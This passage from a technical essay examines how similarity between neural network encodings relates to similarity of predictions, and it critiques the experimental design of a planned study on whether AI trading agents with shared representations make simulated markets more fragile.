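|f₁ − f₂| ≤ |θ₁ − θ₂| |h₁| + |θ₂| |h₁ − h₂|.

Taking the root mean square over the reference distribution gives

forecast distance ≤ C₁ × readout distance + C₂ × representation distance.

Here the readout distance is |θ₁ − θ₂|, C₁ is the root-mean-square length of the first agent's features, and C₂ is the length of the second agent's readout. To use the same constants for every pair of agents, Qiu and Han assume that signals and readouts are bounded and that φ is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

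We can't conclude from an upper limit that similar encodings produce similar forecasts, because the actual distance may lie anywhere below the limit. Suppose again that x1 and x2 are independent and each has a variance of 1. For A and B, the limit is about 6.5, but their forecast distance is 0. For A and D, whose features are identical, the limit is 4 and the forecast distance is about 2.8. A and D therefore disagree more than A and B, even though their encodings are more similar and their limit is lower.

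The inequality is more informative in reverse, as a lower bound on how much the agents' features differ. If two agents disagree more than the difference between their readouts can explain, their features must differ. For example, two agents with the same readout, (1, 1), and a forecast distance of 1 must have a representation distance of at least 1/√2, or about 0.71.

The limit also doesn't confirm Qiu and Han's suspicion that a shared encoding reduces disagreement under stress. When two agents have identical features, the limit in a given state is |θ₁ − θ₂| |h₁|, which grows as the features grow. The traders with C's feature and readouts of 1 and 2 disagree by 2 when the signal is (1, 1), by 20 when it is (10, 10), and by 0 when it is (4, −4). They agree only when their shared feature is zero. A violent crash that produced large features could push their forecasts further apart, unless φ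 capped the features, as tanh does.

### Nearly equal predictions from different encodings

Language models and image classifiers give a probability to every possible word or label, so their encodings can vary less than those of agents that forecast a single number. By the identifiability result described earlier, two models that give exactly equal probabilities have linearly related features, provided the data and labels are varied enough. Nielsen and colleagues asked whether the features are still roughly linearly related when the probabilities are only nearly equal.

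They measured the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For one input, this is the sum over labels of p × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities the two models give to a label. It is zero only if all the probabilities match. Classifiers are usually trained to minimize a closely related quantity.

The models in question have a vector for each label. A label's score is the dot product of its vector with the features of the input, and higher scores become higher probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models as follows:

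1. In the first model, the label vectors all have the same length but point in different directions. The features of each input point most nearly in the direction of the correct label.
2. The second model rearranges the labels, moving each label's inputs along with it. Every input is still closest to the correct label, but the neighbouring labels have changed.
3. Both models' label vectors then grow longer, while the features of the inputs stay where they are. The correct label takes nearly all the probability in both models, so the divergence between them shrinks towards zero.

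If the rearrangement is chosen suitably, no linear map can undo it, however small the divergence becomes. Nielsen and colleagues checked this with the *mean canonical correlation*, the average of the correlations found by CCA. This average is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the two sets of features.

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
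|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The divergence can be small even when two models differ greatly on unlikely labels, because it gives those labels little weight. Suppose one model gives a photograph of a truck probabilities of 0.999 for "truck", 0.0009 for "car" and 0.0001 for "horse", and another swaps the last two. The divergence is only about 0.0018. If both models become more confident and divide the two small probabilities by ten, it falls to 0.00018, yet their probabilities for "car" and "horse" still differ by a factor of nine.

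For traders, the unlikely label might be a crash, which could matter more than any other event. If one agent gives a crash tomorrow a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 0.001%, their probabilities differ by a factor of 100, but the divergence between their forecasts of "crash" or "no crash" is at most about 0.004 in either direction.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in trained networks. They trained image classifiers with only two features on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in another. The networks performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55.

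The divergence between these networks was about 1.13, larger than in any of the constructed pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that equally accurate networks can have different encodings, but weaker evidence that networks with nearly identical predictions do. Nielsen and colleagues note that their proof shows only that such pairs exist, not that training will find them.

### Stricter distances between predictions

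The last column of the table contains a stricter measure, based on log-probabilities. On a log scale, 0.0009 and 0.0001 differ as much as 0.9 and 0.1. For each label, Nielsen and colleagues divide each model's log-probabilities by a measure of how much they vary, subtract one model's scaled values from the other's, and take the standard deviation over inputs. They then do the same for each input, over labels. The *log-likelihood variance distance* is the largest of these standard deviations, unless one of two further terms, which they give very little weight, is larger.

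They proved that this distance does limit how different two encodings can be. If the distance is at most ε and each model has M features, their measure of dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. Because that measure never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25 for two features, or below 0.0005 for 1,000. The distance is about 1.32 for the constructed pairs and about 1.55 for the CIFAR-10 pair, so the bound doesn't limit how different their encodings can be.

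The measure may still be useful when the limit is too loose to guarantee similar encodings. In experiments with small networks, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar encodings, even in those cases.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* uses a simpler measure, the root-mean-square distance between the two models' logits (their scores before conversion to probabilities), with each model's logits centred to average zero across labels. This is the same calculation as forecast distance, applied to a list of scores instead of a single forecast. A small enough logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation, as long as the logits vary enough in every direction that the features can take.

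The paper also explains how much a small KL divergence can guarantee. If neither model ever gives a label a probability below τ, then

logit distance² ≤ (4(ln τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

With τ at 0.001 and a divergence of 0.0001, the logit distance could be as high as 4.4. Language models give most words probabilities far below 0.001, so the limit is of little practical use.

The difference between the measures matters when developers train one network to imitate another. On an artificial task, "student" networks trained to minimise KL divergence from a "teacher" matched its accuracy of 99.9%, but their mean canonical correlation with it was only 0.58, compared with 0.999 for students trained to match its scores. On pictures of birds, attributes such as crest colour could be read from the teacher's features, but hardly from those of the KL students. However, the students trained on scores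 also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher on both tasks, so some of their advantage may come from imitating it better overall.

These guarantees need more labels than features, so they don't cover Qiu and Han's traders, who forecast one number from many features. A researcher could learn more by asking traders for the probabilities of many possible returns, including extreme ones.

### When similarity means recovering the input

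*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* obtains an implication from encodings to tasks by defining similarity in terms of the input. Two encodings, Z₁ and Z₂, are similar if neither adds anything about the input X to what the other already provides:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0.

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information that Z₂ gives about X once Z₁ is known. A and B meet the condition for similarity because each agent's features determine the other's, so neither set adds information about X. A and C don't meet it, because A's features also give the difference between x1 and x2. Similar encodings need not preserve the whole input. For example, an agent whose only feature is 2(x1 + x2) is similar to C, although x1 and x2 can't be recovered from either agent's features.

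Two encodings are *functionally similar* for a task if they meet the same condition with the task's answer in place of X. Suppose the answer depends only on the input. If Z₂ adds nothing about the input, it can't add anything about the answer, because processing the input can't create new information. Similar encodings are therefore functionally similar for every such task. The reverse doesn't hold, since A and C are functionally similar for forecasting x1 + x2 but are not similar.

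A high CKA score or a small representation distance does not guarantee this. In the earlier example, an agent with features 3x1 and x2 and another with 3x1 and x3 had a CKA of about 0.99. Their encodings are not similar under the usable-information definition, because each contains a feature the other lacks, however little that feature varies.

That strictness makes the definition hard to apply, since no two trained networks are likely to meet it exactly. The paper's score is the lower share of variance explained when each encoding is predicted from the other. The agents in the example would score 0.9, because x1 accounts for 90% of the variance in each encoding. Agents can therefore score high here too despite a missing feature, and the guarantee applies only at a score of 1.

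Information is "usable" here if a permitted method can extract it. If only linear maps are permitted, an encoding that stores x1 in a complicated nonlinear form may count as lacking it. The implication then holds only if applying one permitted method after another is also permitted. Linear maps meet this condition, but networks with one hidden layer of fixed size generally don't.

Experiments with 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers fit the theory. To test functional similarity, the researchers fed one network's features through a small trained map into the later layers of another and checked whether the second network kept at least 95% of its accuracy. Nearly all pairs passed as the similarity score approached 1, but many pairs with low scores also passed. In the simpler networks, CKA and RSA closely tracked the paper's score, so they may be reasonable substitutes for it, though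 they lack its guarantee.

The implication applies to the best forecast anyone could make from today's signals, because that forecast is a function of the signals. It doesn't apply to future returns themselves, which also depend on news that hasn't yet arrived. If two traders' encodings were similar in this strict sense, new readouts, possibly nonlinear ones, could make the best forecast equally well from either encoding.

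## Matching populations on forecast disagreement while representations vary

Representation distance limits how far two agents' forecasts can differ, but forecasts can differ by much less than that limit, so a researcher can hold forecast disagreement fixed and vary the encodings. Qiu and Han plan to test whether a common encoding makes a market fragile by comparing *matched populations*, groups of trading agents that have about the same amount of internal forecast disagreement but differ in how similarly their members encode the market. A researcher can produce such groups by rebuilding existing agents or by selecting from a large number of random ones. The alternative to matching is to let forecast disagreement vary and correct for it statistically.

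### Rebuilding agents without changing their forecasts

Rebuilding gives the closest match, because each agent keeps its forecasts while its encoding changes. A linear agent can be rebuilt with any invertible matrix Q. For ReLU networks, earlier work had identified several changes that don't affect the output, the simplest of which is to reorder the units along with their weights. Braun and colleagues drew on this work and tested four other changes on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image collection. The last two columns compare each rebuilt network with the original as the noise increases.

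| Change | How it works | Error with noisy images | Error with noisy weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number | Same | Rises faster |
| Silent units | Add units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero | Same | Rises faster |
| Duplication | Copy each unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies | Same | Rises faster, but the noise partly averages out |
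| Unobserved inputs | Change how units respond to patterns of pixels that never occur in the training images | Rises faster | Same |

Each original network had 1,024 hidden units, and Braun and colleagues repeated the tests with eight sets of starting weights. With almost no noise, the rebuilt networks made no more errors on new images than the originals. The original encodings were task-specific, with similarity matrices that reflected the ten digits. Exact rebuilding could make the matrix task-agnostic without changing any output.

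The change to unobserved inputs preserves the forecast exactly only for data like the training data, so two traders that differ in this way could still disagree in their first credit crisis. The other changes preserve the forecast for every possible signal.

Silent units can be used to build matched traders. Suppose the signal contains five independent numbers, x1 to x5, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In a *uniform* group, three traders all have the features (x1 + x2, x3). In a *varied* group, the three traders have (x1 + x2, x3), (x1 + x2, x4) and (x1 + x2, x5). The readouts in both groups are (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). Because the second weight is always 0, both groups make the same three forecasts in every state, including a crash. But the representation distance between any two traders is 0 in the uniform group and about 1.4 in the varied group.

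If the groups also have the same risk aversion and starting positions, they will place the same orders while their readouts stay fixed, because a trader's encoding affects its orders only through its forecast. Any difference between the groups must come from learning. Under Qiu and Han's learning rule, an error changes the weight on every feature that is nonzero at the time, so the silent features soon begin to affect forecasts. The uniform traders would all begin to respond to x3, while the varied traders would begin to respond to three different indicators. An exact match therefore isolates the effect of an encoding on what agents learn next.

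### Preserving forecasts or only labels

In one MNIST experiment, Braun and colleagues let the network's scores change as well. They adjusted a trained network until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images, displayed together, formed a picture of two elephants. The only requirement was that the network assign every training image to the same digit as before.

A network's scores can change a lot without changing any label. For example, two models can choose the same answer with very different confidence. The elephants show how freely an encoding can vary when only the labels for known images must stay the same. They are weaker evidence about encodings that must preserve every score, and the exact changes in the table are better evidence for those.

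For traders, the corresponding choice is between matching forecasts and matching decisions to buy or sell. A trader that forecasts x1 + x2 and one that forecasts 3(x1 + x2) always agree on the direction, but their forecast distance is about 2.8. In Qiu and Han's model, the second trader would aim for larger positions. If two groups were matched only on direction, one could trade in much larger amounts than the other, which might cause more crashes regardless of their encodings.

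### Selecting groups from many candidates

Qiu and Han start with random agents and look for groups that happen to match:

1. They generate a large number of candidate populations. For each one, they calculate the average representation distance and the average forecast distance over all pairs of agents, using the same reference distribution for both.
2. They choose one group with a low representation distance, whose agents disagree because their readouts differ, and one with a high representation distance. The two groups' average forecast distances must differ by less than 5%.
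3. If fewer than 3% of candidates yield a match, they sort all the candidates into bins by forecast distance. Within each bin, they compare populations with high and low representation distances.
4. They run the chosen groups through a long calm phase and check that forecast correlation, position correlation and volatility are similar in both.
5. They apply a series of large shocks to the asset's underlying value and compare how the groups respond.

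They expect the groups to behave alike in the calm phase. Under stress, they expect the group with similar encodings to trade more in step, put more strain on liquidity and suffer more extreme losses. The April 2026 draft reports no outcomes, and its entry in the economics index IDEAS lists no journal version.

Selection matches the two groups' disagreement only on average, so they can disagree equally on ordinary days and unequally in a crash, as Qiu and Han expect. An exact rebuild keeps disagreement equal in the crash too, so it cannot show this pattern before the agents start to learn.

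The differences that remain under a 5% tolerance probably won't be random, which makes the tolerance harder to justify. Varied encodings tend to add to forecast disagreement, so the varied group will usually have the slightly higher forecast distance. For example, distances of 1.00 for the similar group and 1.04 for the varied group would pass the test, but the similar group's lower disagreement might then explain some of any extra fragility it shows. The same problem affects the bins, especially wide ones. A simple remedy is to choose matches so that the similar group has the higher forecast distance in half of them.

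### One encoder with several readouts

The reverse match holds the encoding fixed and varies the forecasts, as with agents A and D. Machine learning researchers already build groups like this, called *last-layer ensembles*, to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) describes one with 16 readouts on top of a frozen image network with 768 features. The readouts differ only in their random starting weights, and the paper suggests they probably converge to similar solutions during training.

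*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) calls this convergence *diversity collapse* and attributes it to the readouts sharing the same features, labels and training objective. To counter this, it adds an objective that encourages the readouts to disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

Another remedy is to force the readouts' weights apart. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) made the readouts perpendicular, which raised the diversity of their weights from 0.212 to 0.909 with no loss of accuracy in sorting newsgroup posts by topic. But diverse weights don't guarantee diverse forecasts. The readouts (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if x1 and x2 each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the forecast distance between two agents with these readouts is only about 0.14.

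Diversity collapse could undermine the matched design, because a group of traders with nearly identical encodings is close to a last-layer ensemble. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent again, and the daily return is x1 + x2 plus noise. In one pair, both traders have the features (x1, x2), and their readouts are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The other pair consists of two specialists, one with only the feature x1 and the other with only x2, each with a readout of 1. In each pair, one trader forecasts x1 and the other x2, so the two pairs start with exactly the same forecasts.

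After a long calm phase, the two pairs of traders no longer match on forecast disagreement. With a learning rate of 0.01, the forecast distance between the traders who share an encoding falls from 1.41 to about 0.53 after 100 days and 0.07 after 300, as both approach the best readout, (1, 1). The specialists stay about 1.41 apart because each already makes the best forecast it can from its one feature.

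Qiu and Han expect beliefs to converge through learning during calm periods. Their calm-phase check would reveal the mismatch but not correct it. Freezing the readouts until the first shock would preserve the match, although a real firm would probably have retrained its agents by then.

### The factorial design and its controls

Qiu and Han's main experiment tests every combination of three conditions (a *factorial design*) without matching forecasts. The agents' encodings, risk aversion and learning rates can each be similar or varied, which makes eight configurations. Qiu and Han plan to simulate each one many times and use a regression to estimate how the conditions, alone and in combination, affect outcomes such as the frequency of crashes. A further experiment varies only the spread of the encodings, in 15 steps.

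Qiu and Han's main estimate is β_W, the coefficient for similar encodings. They code each condition as 0 for varied and 1 for similar and include every interaction between conditions, so β_W measures the effect of similar encodings only when risk aversion and learning rates both vary. Averaging the effect over all configurations requires adding to β_W half of each two-way interaction that involves encodings and a quarter of the three-way interaction. Qiu and Han treat the interactions as secondary findings, but β_W alone could miss a danger that arises only when traders also have similar risk aversion.

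Each condition is supposed to change how much the agents vary without changing their average. This is difficult for risk aversion because it appears in the denominator of a trader's target position. Suppose changing position costs nothing. A trader whose risk aversion multiplied by perceived variance is 1 will aim for a position equal to its forecast, r. If this product is instead 0.5 for one trader and 1.5 for another, the average is still 1, but they aim for 2r and 0.67r, so their average position is a third larger. With an adjustment cost of 1 and no existing positions, the increase is only about 7%. Choosing the spread of risk aversion so that average positions stay equal would remove the increase.

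Similar encodings also need a common matrix to cluster around, and one matrix might discard information that another keeps. If every simulation used the same matrix, that matrix's flaws could look like an effect of sharing. Drawing a new common matrix for each simulation would avoid this.

Qiu and Han add three *negative controls*, each removing a possible cause to see what remains. One holds liquidity constant, so that large orders can't make the market progressively harder to trade in. Another uses linear features. In the third, all agents see the same state but encode it through widely dispersed matrices. If that market were as fragile as one with similar encodings, shared signals could explain the fragility without shared encodings.

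However, none of the eight configurations varies what the agents see, so the third control closely resembles the configurations with varied encodings. A more informative addition would give agents different signals and a common encoder. Simulations in *Homogeneous AI Traders, Endogenous Liquidity, and Phase Reversals in Tail Risk* suggest that signals need their own test. They separated shared signals from shared update rules and shared risk models. Shared signals mainly produced long periods of high stress, while shared update rules mainly made such periods start more often. Shared risk models had comparatively little effect on their own.

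### Adjusting for forecast disagreement

Statistical adjustment uses all the candidate populations, including those without a match. For example, a researcher could simulate each population and fit the equation

crash rate = a + b × representation distance + c × forecast distance.

Here b estimates how the crash rate changes with representation distance when forecast distance stays the same. Outside researchers can also use adjustment to study commercial language models, which they usually can't rebuild.

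The equation assumes that both relationships are linear, and it will produce an estimate even if no populations with similar and varied encodings have comparable forecast distances. If forecast distances were all below 1 in populations with similar encodings and all above 2 in populations with varied encodings, b would depend entirely on extending the lines into the gap.

Medical researchers face this problem when patients in a trial take other medicines. *Estimation of treatment effects in presence of differential use* (2026) explains that the effect a drug would have if nobody took anything else is easy to define, but real data typically contain too little support to estimate it. For trading agents, the remedy is to plot the two distances first and limit the analysis to the range where both kinds of population occur. Comparing populations within narrow bins, as Qiu and Han suggest, also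 avoids assuming a straight-line relationship.

### Equal disagreement can require unequal readouts

Selecting groups with equal forecast distances usually means that they differ in more than their encodings. Rearranging the limit on forecast distance shows why:

readout distance ≥ (forecast distance − C₂ × representation distance) / C₁.

Suppose C₁ and C₂ are both 1.41, and the forecast distance is 1 in both groups. If two agents have a representation distance of 0.1, their encodings are nearly the same, so their readouts must differ by at least 0.61 to produce that disagreement. If their representation distance is 2, the lower bound on readout distance is negative, so their readouts could be identical and the disagreement could come entirely from their features.

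This matters if readouts directly affect the market. In the following invented example, a wide spread of readouts prevents some crashes, while encodings have no effect on them. All four kinds of population are equally common.

| Encodings | Spread of readouts | Forecast distance | Crashes per 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Narrow | 1 | 10 |
| Similar | Wide | 2 | 6 |
| Varied | Narrow | 2 | 10 |
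| Varied | Wide | 3 | 6 |

Without matching, populations average 8 crashes per 1,000 days whether their encodings are similar or varied, which correctly suggests that encodings make no difference. If we match populations at a forecast distance of 2, those with similar encodings have 6 crashes and those with varied encodings have 10. Similar encodings now look safer, even though encodings have no effect. If a wide spread of readouts caused crashes instead of preventing them, similar encodings would look more dangerous.

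Populations with similar and varied encodings cannot also be matched on the spread of readouts, because no two such populations have both the same spread and the same forecast distance. Qiu and Han could instead add the spread of readouts as a fourth condition in their factorial design, which would then have 16 configurations instead of eight. In the example, comparing similar and varied encodings separately at each spread gives the right answer, but forecast disagreement is then no longer equal.

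The groups with silent features avoid the problem altogether. They have the same forecasts, the same readouts and features of the same size, so only their encodings differ. However, they differ only in features that the traders don't yet use. Comparing them can therefore show whether it is dangerous for traders to learn from the same unused features, but not whether it is dangerous for traders to already depend on the same features.

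Exchanging readouts is a useful check when the features line up. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained 15 sets of small additions to a frozen network, each from a different random start, to predict brain activity. Pairing one set with a readout trained alongside another lowered the score by 0.0012, and pairing it with a readout refitted for another lowered it by 0.0024. Both drops were smaller than the variation between random starts. When all the sets used one common readout, the changes they made to the predictions correlated at 0.934, so the sets had learned nearly the same thing, and differences in readouts weren't masking any disagreement.

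The exchange works because every set modifies the same frozen network. If A and B exchanged readouts, A would forecast x1 and B would forecast 4x1 − 2x2, which would show little except that their features mean different things. For Qiu and Han's traders, the check would suit only the group whose matrices cluster around a common one, not the group whose matrices are widely dispersed.

### Holding a consequence fixed

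The invented market is an example of a well-known problem in statistics, where holding a consequence fixed can distort the estimated effect of its cause. Here the consequence is forecast disagreement, which is partly caused by encodings. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) explains that this distortion can happen even in a randomised trial. If the treatment and some other factor both affect the consequence, and the other factor also affects the outcome, then comparing cases with the same consequence can show a link between treatment and outcome even when the treatment doesn't change anyone's outcome. In the invented market, the other factor is the spread of readouts.

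In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) demonstrated the problem with an experiment on 1,234 people recruited online. Everyone read a short biography of a Colorado judge, but only some read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This information lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale.

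Montgomery and colleagues then looked only at participants who placed themselves within one point of the judge on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Among them, the same information appeared to raise support by 0.257 points. This was because mentioning Trump made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about him were more conservative themselves. Their average position was 4.63, compared with 3.65 for those who felt close to her without that information. The experimenters had assigned people at random, but selecting on a consequence of the assignment made the groups unequal.

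Even specialists often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that nearly half selected participants or adjusted results using a variable the treatment could have affected.

The same thing can happen in the matched design without any time passing. Even if Qiu and Han assign encodings at random, once they keep only the populations with a certain forecast distance, those with similar encodings will tend to have unusually diverse readouts.

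Even without any such distortion, matching on forecast disagreement captures only part of the effect of similar encodings. Suppose similar encodings reduce forecast distance from 2 to 1, each unit of forecast distance prevents 5 crashes per 1,000 days, and similar encodings also cause 2 extra crashes per 1,000 days through another route. Their total effect is 7 extra crashes, but a perfectly matched comparison would show only 2 because it leaves out the 5 caused by lower disagreement. A reader could wrongly conclude that similar encodings have little effect.

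*Mediation analysis* separates these parts. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) splits the *total effect* of a treatment into the sum of a *natural indirect effect*, which works through an intermediate variable, and a *natural direct effect*, which doesn't. Here the indirect effect is 5 and the direct effect is 2. A matched comparison at a chosen level of disagreement estimates a *controlled direct effect*, which may depend on that level. For example, similar encodings might do extra harm only when traders already disagree very little. Qiu and Han could check this by matching at several forecast distances.

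*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes that a controlled direct effect is often sensible to estimate. For regulators who already track how much trading firms' forecasts differ, this effect is close to what they need to decide whether to inspect encodings too. But regulators who want to know whether requiring different encodings would prevent crashes need the total effect, which the factorial design estimates. The estimate of the controlled direct effect will also be wrong if something else, such as the spread of readouts, affects both forecast disagreement and crashes.

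Natural effects are controversial because they combine two incompatible conditions. The direct effect depends on what would happen to a market with similar encodings if it had the forecast distance it would have had with varied encodings. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that no physical experiment can put the same subject in both conditions at once, so a strict follower of the philosopher Karl Popper would regard claims about natural effects as metaphysics. The objection is much weaker for a simulated market, because a researcher can run it twice with the same random numbers. The researcher could record the forecast distance with varied encodings, then impose it on the market with similar ones. Imposing it is still difficult, because doing so through the readouts would make the readouts differ again.

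Not adjusting can also be a mistake when researchers can't assign the treatment at random. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, described two situations in which adjusting for a consequence may be advisable:

- The consequence stands in for an important earlier difference that nobody measured. For example, students' test scores in their second year of high school might stand in for missing scores from before they started.
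- The groups differ greatly on something that the treatment shouldn't have affected much, which suggests that they were different to begin with.

In a simulation, the experimenter knows every agent's weights, but real trading firms keep their readouts secret, so a study of them could use disagreement in calm markets as a stand-in for unseen differences in strategy. Rosenbaum advised checking how far the conclusions depend on assumptions about the treatment's effect on such a stand-in. For trading firms, that would mean repeating the analysis under a range of assumptions, from encodings having no effect on calm-market disagreement to their causing most of it.

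### Equal averages with unequal pairs or states

Two groups can have the same average forecast distance while their members disagree in different patterns. Suppose all six pairs in one group of four traders have a forecast distance of 1. In another group, three traders always make the same forecast and the fourth is at a distance of 2 from each of them. Three pairs then have a distance of 0 and three a distance of 2, so the average is again 1. The groups match exactly by Qiu and Han's criterion, but three of the four traders in the second group would sell at the same moment if they had the same risk aversion and positions.

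A better criterion would compare all the pairwise distances, from smallest to largest, as well as the average. The researcher could also report the size of the largest cluster of traders with nearly identical forecasts. If few candidates met the stricter criterion, the researcher could rebuild agents exactly, which would satisfy it because every pair keeps its original distance.

Averaging over states causes a similar problem, as with the pair of agents who usually disagree but make identical forecasts in a crash. Matching calm and crash states separately would solve it but would also remove the loss of disagreement under stress that Qiu and Han want to study, so it seems best to run the experiment both ways. If similar encodings lead to more crashes when only calm states match, but not when crash states match too, the loss of disagreement is the likely cause. If the difference persists when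 the groups have the same readouts and match exactly in every state at the start of the shock, the likely cause is what the agents learn afterwards.

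## Does a shared representation matter once forecast disagreement is matched?

Qiu and Han expect traders who share an encoding to do worse in a crisis than traders with varied encodings, even if the two groups disagreed equally beforehand. Their argument has four steps:

1. Traders with a common encoding have common blind spots, so they overlook the same signals and make the same errors.
2. Under stress, the forecasts of these traders move closer together.
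3. Traders whose forecasts converge take similar positions, so they sell at the same time.
4. The market struggles to absorb so many sales at once, and the price falls further.

The market model supports the claims about positions and prices fairly directly. The claim that stress reduces disagreement is much less certain, although a similar effect can occur once traders start to learn from a shock.

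### How forecasts move prices in the model

Traders in this market all deal with one market maker, who absorbs any difference between what they buy and what they sell. The price at the end of each period is

P = F + λQ − ψI,

where F is the asset's underlying value, Q is the number of shares traders buy minus the number they sell, and I is the market maker's stock of shares. The coefficient λ sets how far orders move the price, and ψ sets the discount when the market maker already holds a lot of shares. Suppose both are 1 and the market maker starts with no shares. If traders sell three more shares than they buy, Q is −3 and I is 3, so the price ends up 6 below the underlying value.

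Both coefficients rise in the next period if the market maker is left with a large stock. For λ, the rule is

λ = λ₀ × (1 + αI² / (1 + βI²)),

where β limits how high λ can go. If λ₀ and α are 1 and β is 0.1, a stock of three shares raises λ to about 5.7, so a second wave of selling does much more damage than the first.

Synchronised selling is therefore costly in this market, but traders can synchronise without sharing an encoding. The position rule, (r + kD) / (v + k), also lowers a trader's target position when v, its risk aversion multiplied by perceived variance, rises. Suppose k, the cost of changing position, is 1 and a trader who forecasts 4 holds 4 shares, which is its target when v is 1. If a shock raises v to 9, the target drops to 0.8, and the trader sells 3.2 shares without changing its forecast. Because all traders use the same estimate of variance, others who hold shares will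 cut their positions at the same moment, whatever their encodings.

Qiu and Han also describe a slower build-up before the crash. They expect shared encodings to produce smoother price trends, which lower perceived variance and encourage traders to take larger positions. In the same example, a fall in v from 1 to 0.25 would eventually raise the trader's position from 4 shares to 16. Their calm-phase check should also cover the size of positions, because two groups with equally correlated positions could have very different amounts to sell.

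### Does a larger shock reduce disagreement?

Exactly matched groups place the same orders as long as their readouts stay fixed. Those orders produce the same price, estimates of variance and trading costs, and state in the next period. The two markets therefore remain identical through any crash, however different their agents' encodings are.

Groups that match only on average could still come apart in a crash. One way to test whether a shared encoding would cause this is to make a shock larger without changing its direction, by multiplying every number in the signal by a. If the features use ReLU and have no biases (constants added before the nonlinear step), multiplying the signal by a positive a multiplies every feature by a as well. The forecast then obeys

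f(aS) = a · f(S).

*A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) proves this property for ReLU networks of any depth without biases. Disagreement has the same property because it is a difference between forecasts. If two groups have forecast distances of 1.00 and 1.04 over a set of calm states, and a crisis makes every state ten times larger, their distances become 10.0 and 10.4. Disagreement has grown in both groups, but they match as well as before.

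Qiu and Han's features, φ(WS), have no biases, but Qiu and Han don't specify the function φ. Theiss and colleagues show that, among the standard choices, only ReLU, its variant leaky ReLU, and the identity function scale in this way. Biases may not matter much in a severe crisis. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that a random ReLU network with biases usually responds to small changes in very large inputs almost exactly as it would without them.

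With tanh, which levels off at 1 and −1, a large shock can reduce disagreement, but it may do so between traders with different encodings rather than between traders who share one. Suppose two traders share the feature tanh(x1) and have readouts of 1 and 2. Their disagreement rises from 0.76 when x1 is 1 to 1.00 when x1 is 100. Two other traders both have a readout of 1, but one has the feature tanh(x1) and the other tanh(0.1x1). Their disagreement falls from 0.66 when x1 is 1 to almost nothing when x1 is 100, because both features have levelled off at 1.

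A real crisis also changes the direction of the signal, and a shared encoding can then reduce disagreement. Suppose all traders have the features max(0, x1) and max(0, x2). In a crash that makes both indicators negative, both features are zero, so every trader forecasts zero whatever its readout. A trader with the features max(0, −x1) and max(0, −x2) would still respond.

This kind of failure is unlikely when a shared encoding has many random features. If the entries of W are drawn at random from a distribution symmetric around zero, each ReLU feature has an even chance of being zero in any given state. With ten features, the chance that all are zero is 1 in 1,024. Trained encoders aren't random, though, and may leave out directions that were rare in their training data. A shock's size alone doesn't reduce disagreement, so the claim that stress reduces it is best seen as a claim about particular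 gaps in particular encodings.

Evidence from share prices also shows that stress doesn't always reduce disagreement. *Machine Forecast Disagreement* (Bali, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) simulated 100 investors forecasting returns on US shares from 153 characteristics of each share, such as the company's size and profitability. Each investor trained its own random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 76 of these characteristics chosen at random. The investors generally disagreed more during economic and market downturns. But any two of them shared only about 38 characteristics on average, so they resemble a group with varied encodings. The result leaves open what would happen if all the investors used the same characteristics.

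### Shared blind spots and common errors

A group of traders can all be wrong in the same direction without agreeing any more than usual. To separate the two, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, a study of language models in simulated asset markets, use the identity

average squared error = common error + dispersion.

The *common error* is the squared error of the group's average forecast, and the *dispersion* is the average squared distance of each forecast from that average.

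Suppose the next return is x1 + x2 + x3, where x3 measures stress in credit markets. Neither trader in the first pair has a feature for x3, but one trader in the second pair does.

| Pair | x3 | Return | Forecasts | Common error | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | 0 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared blind spot | −10 | −8 | 1 and 3 | 100 | 1 |
| One trader sees x3 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
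| One trader sees x3 | −10 | −8 | 1 and −7 | 25 | 16 |

The shock raises the first pair's common error from 0 to 100 but doesn't change their disagreement. They then disagree less than the second pair only because the second pair's disagreement has grown. Researchers who record simulated forecasts only during the crisis could wrongly conclude that the first pair's disagreement fell, so they need to compare each group with its own calm period.

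A blind spot also doesn't directly cause a sell-off, because the traders who miss x3 have no reason to change their positions, while the trader who sees it sells. A shared blind spot can make a crash worse only if traders overlook a reason to buy or later react to the losses.

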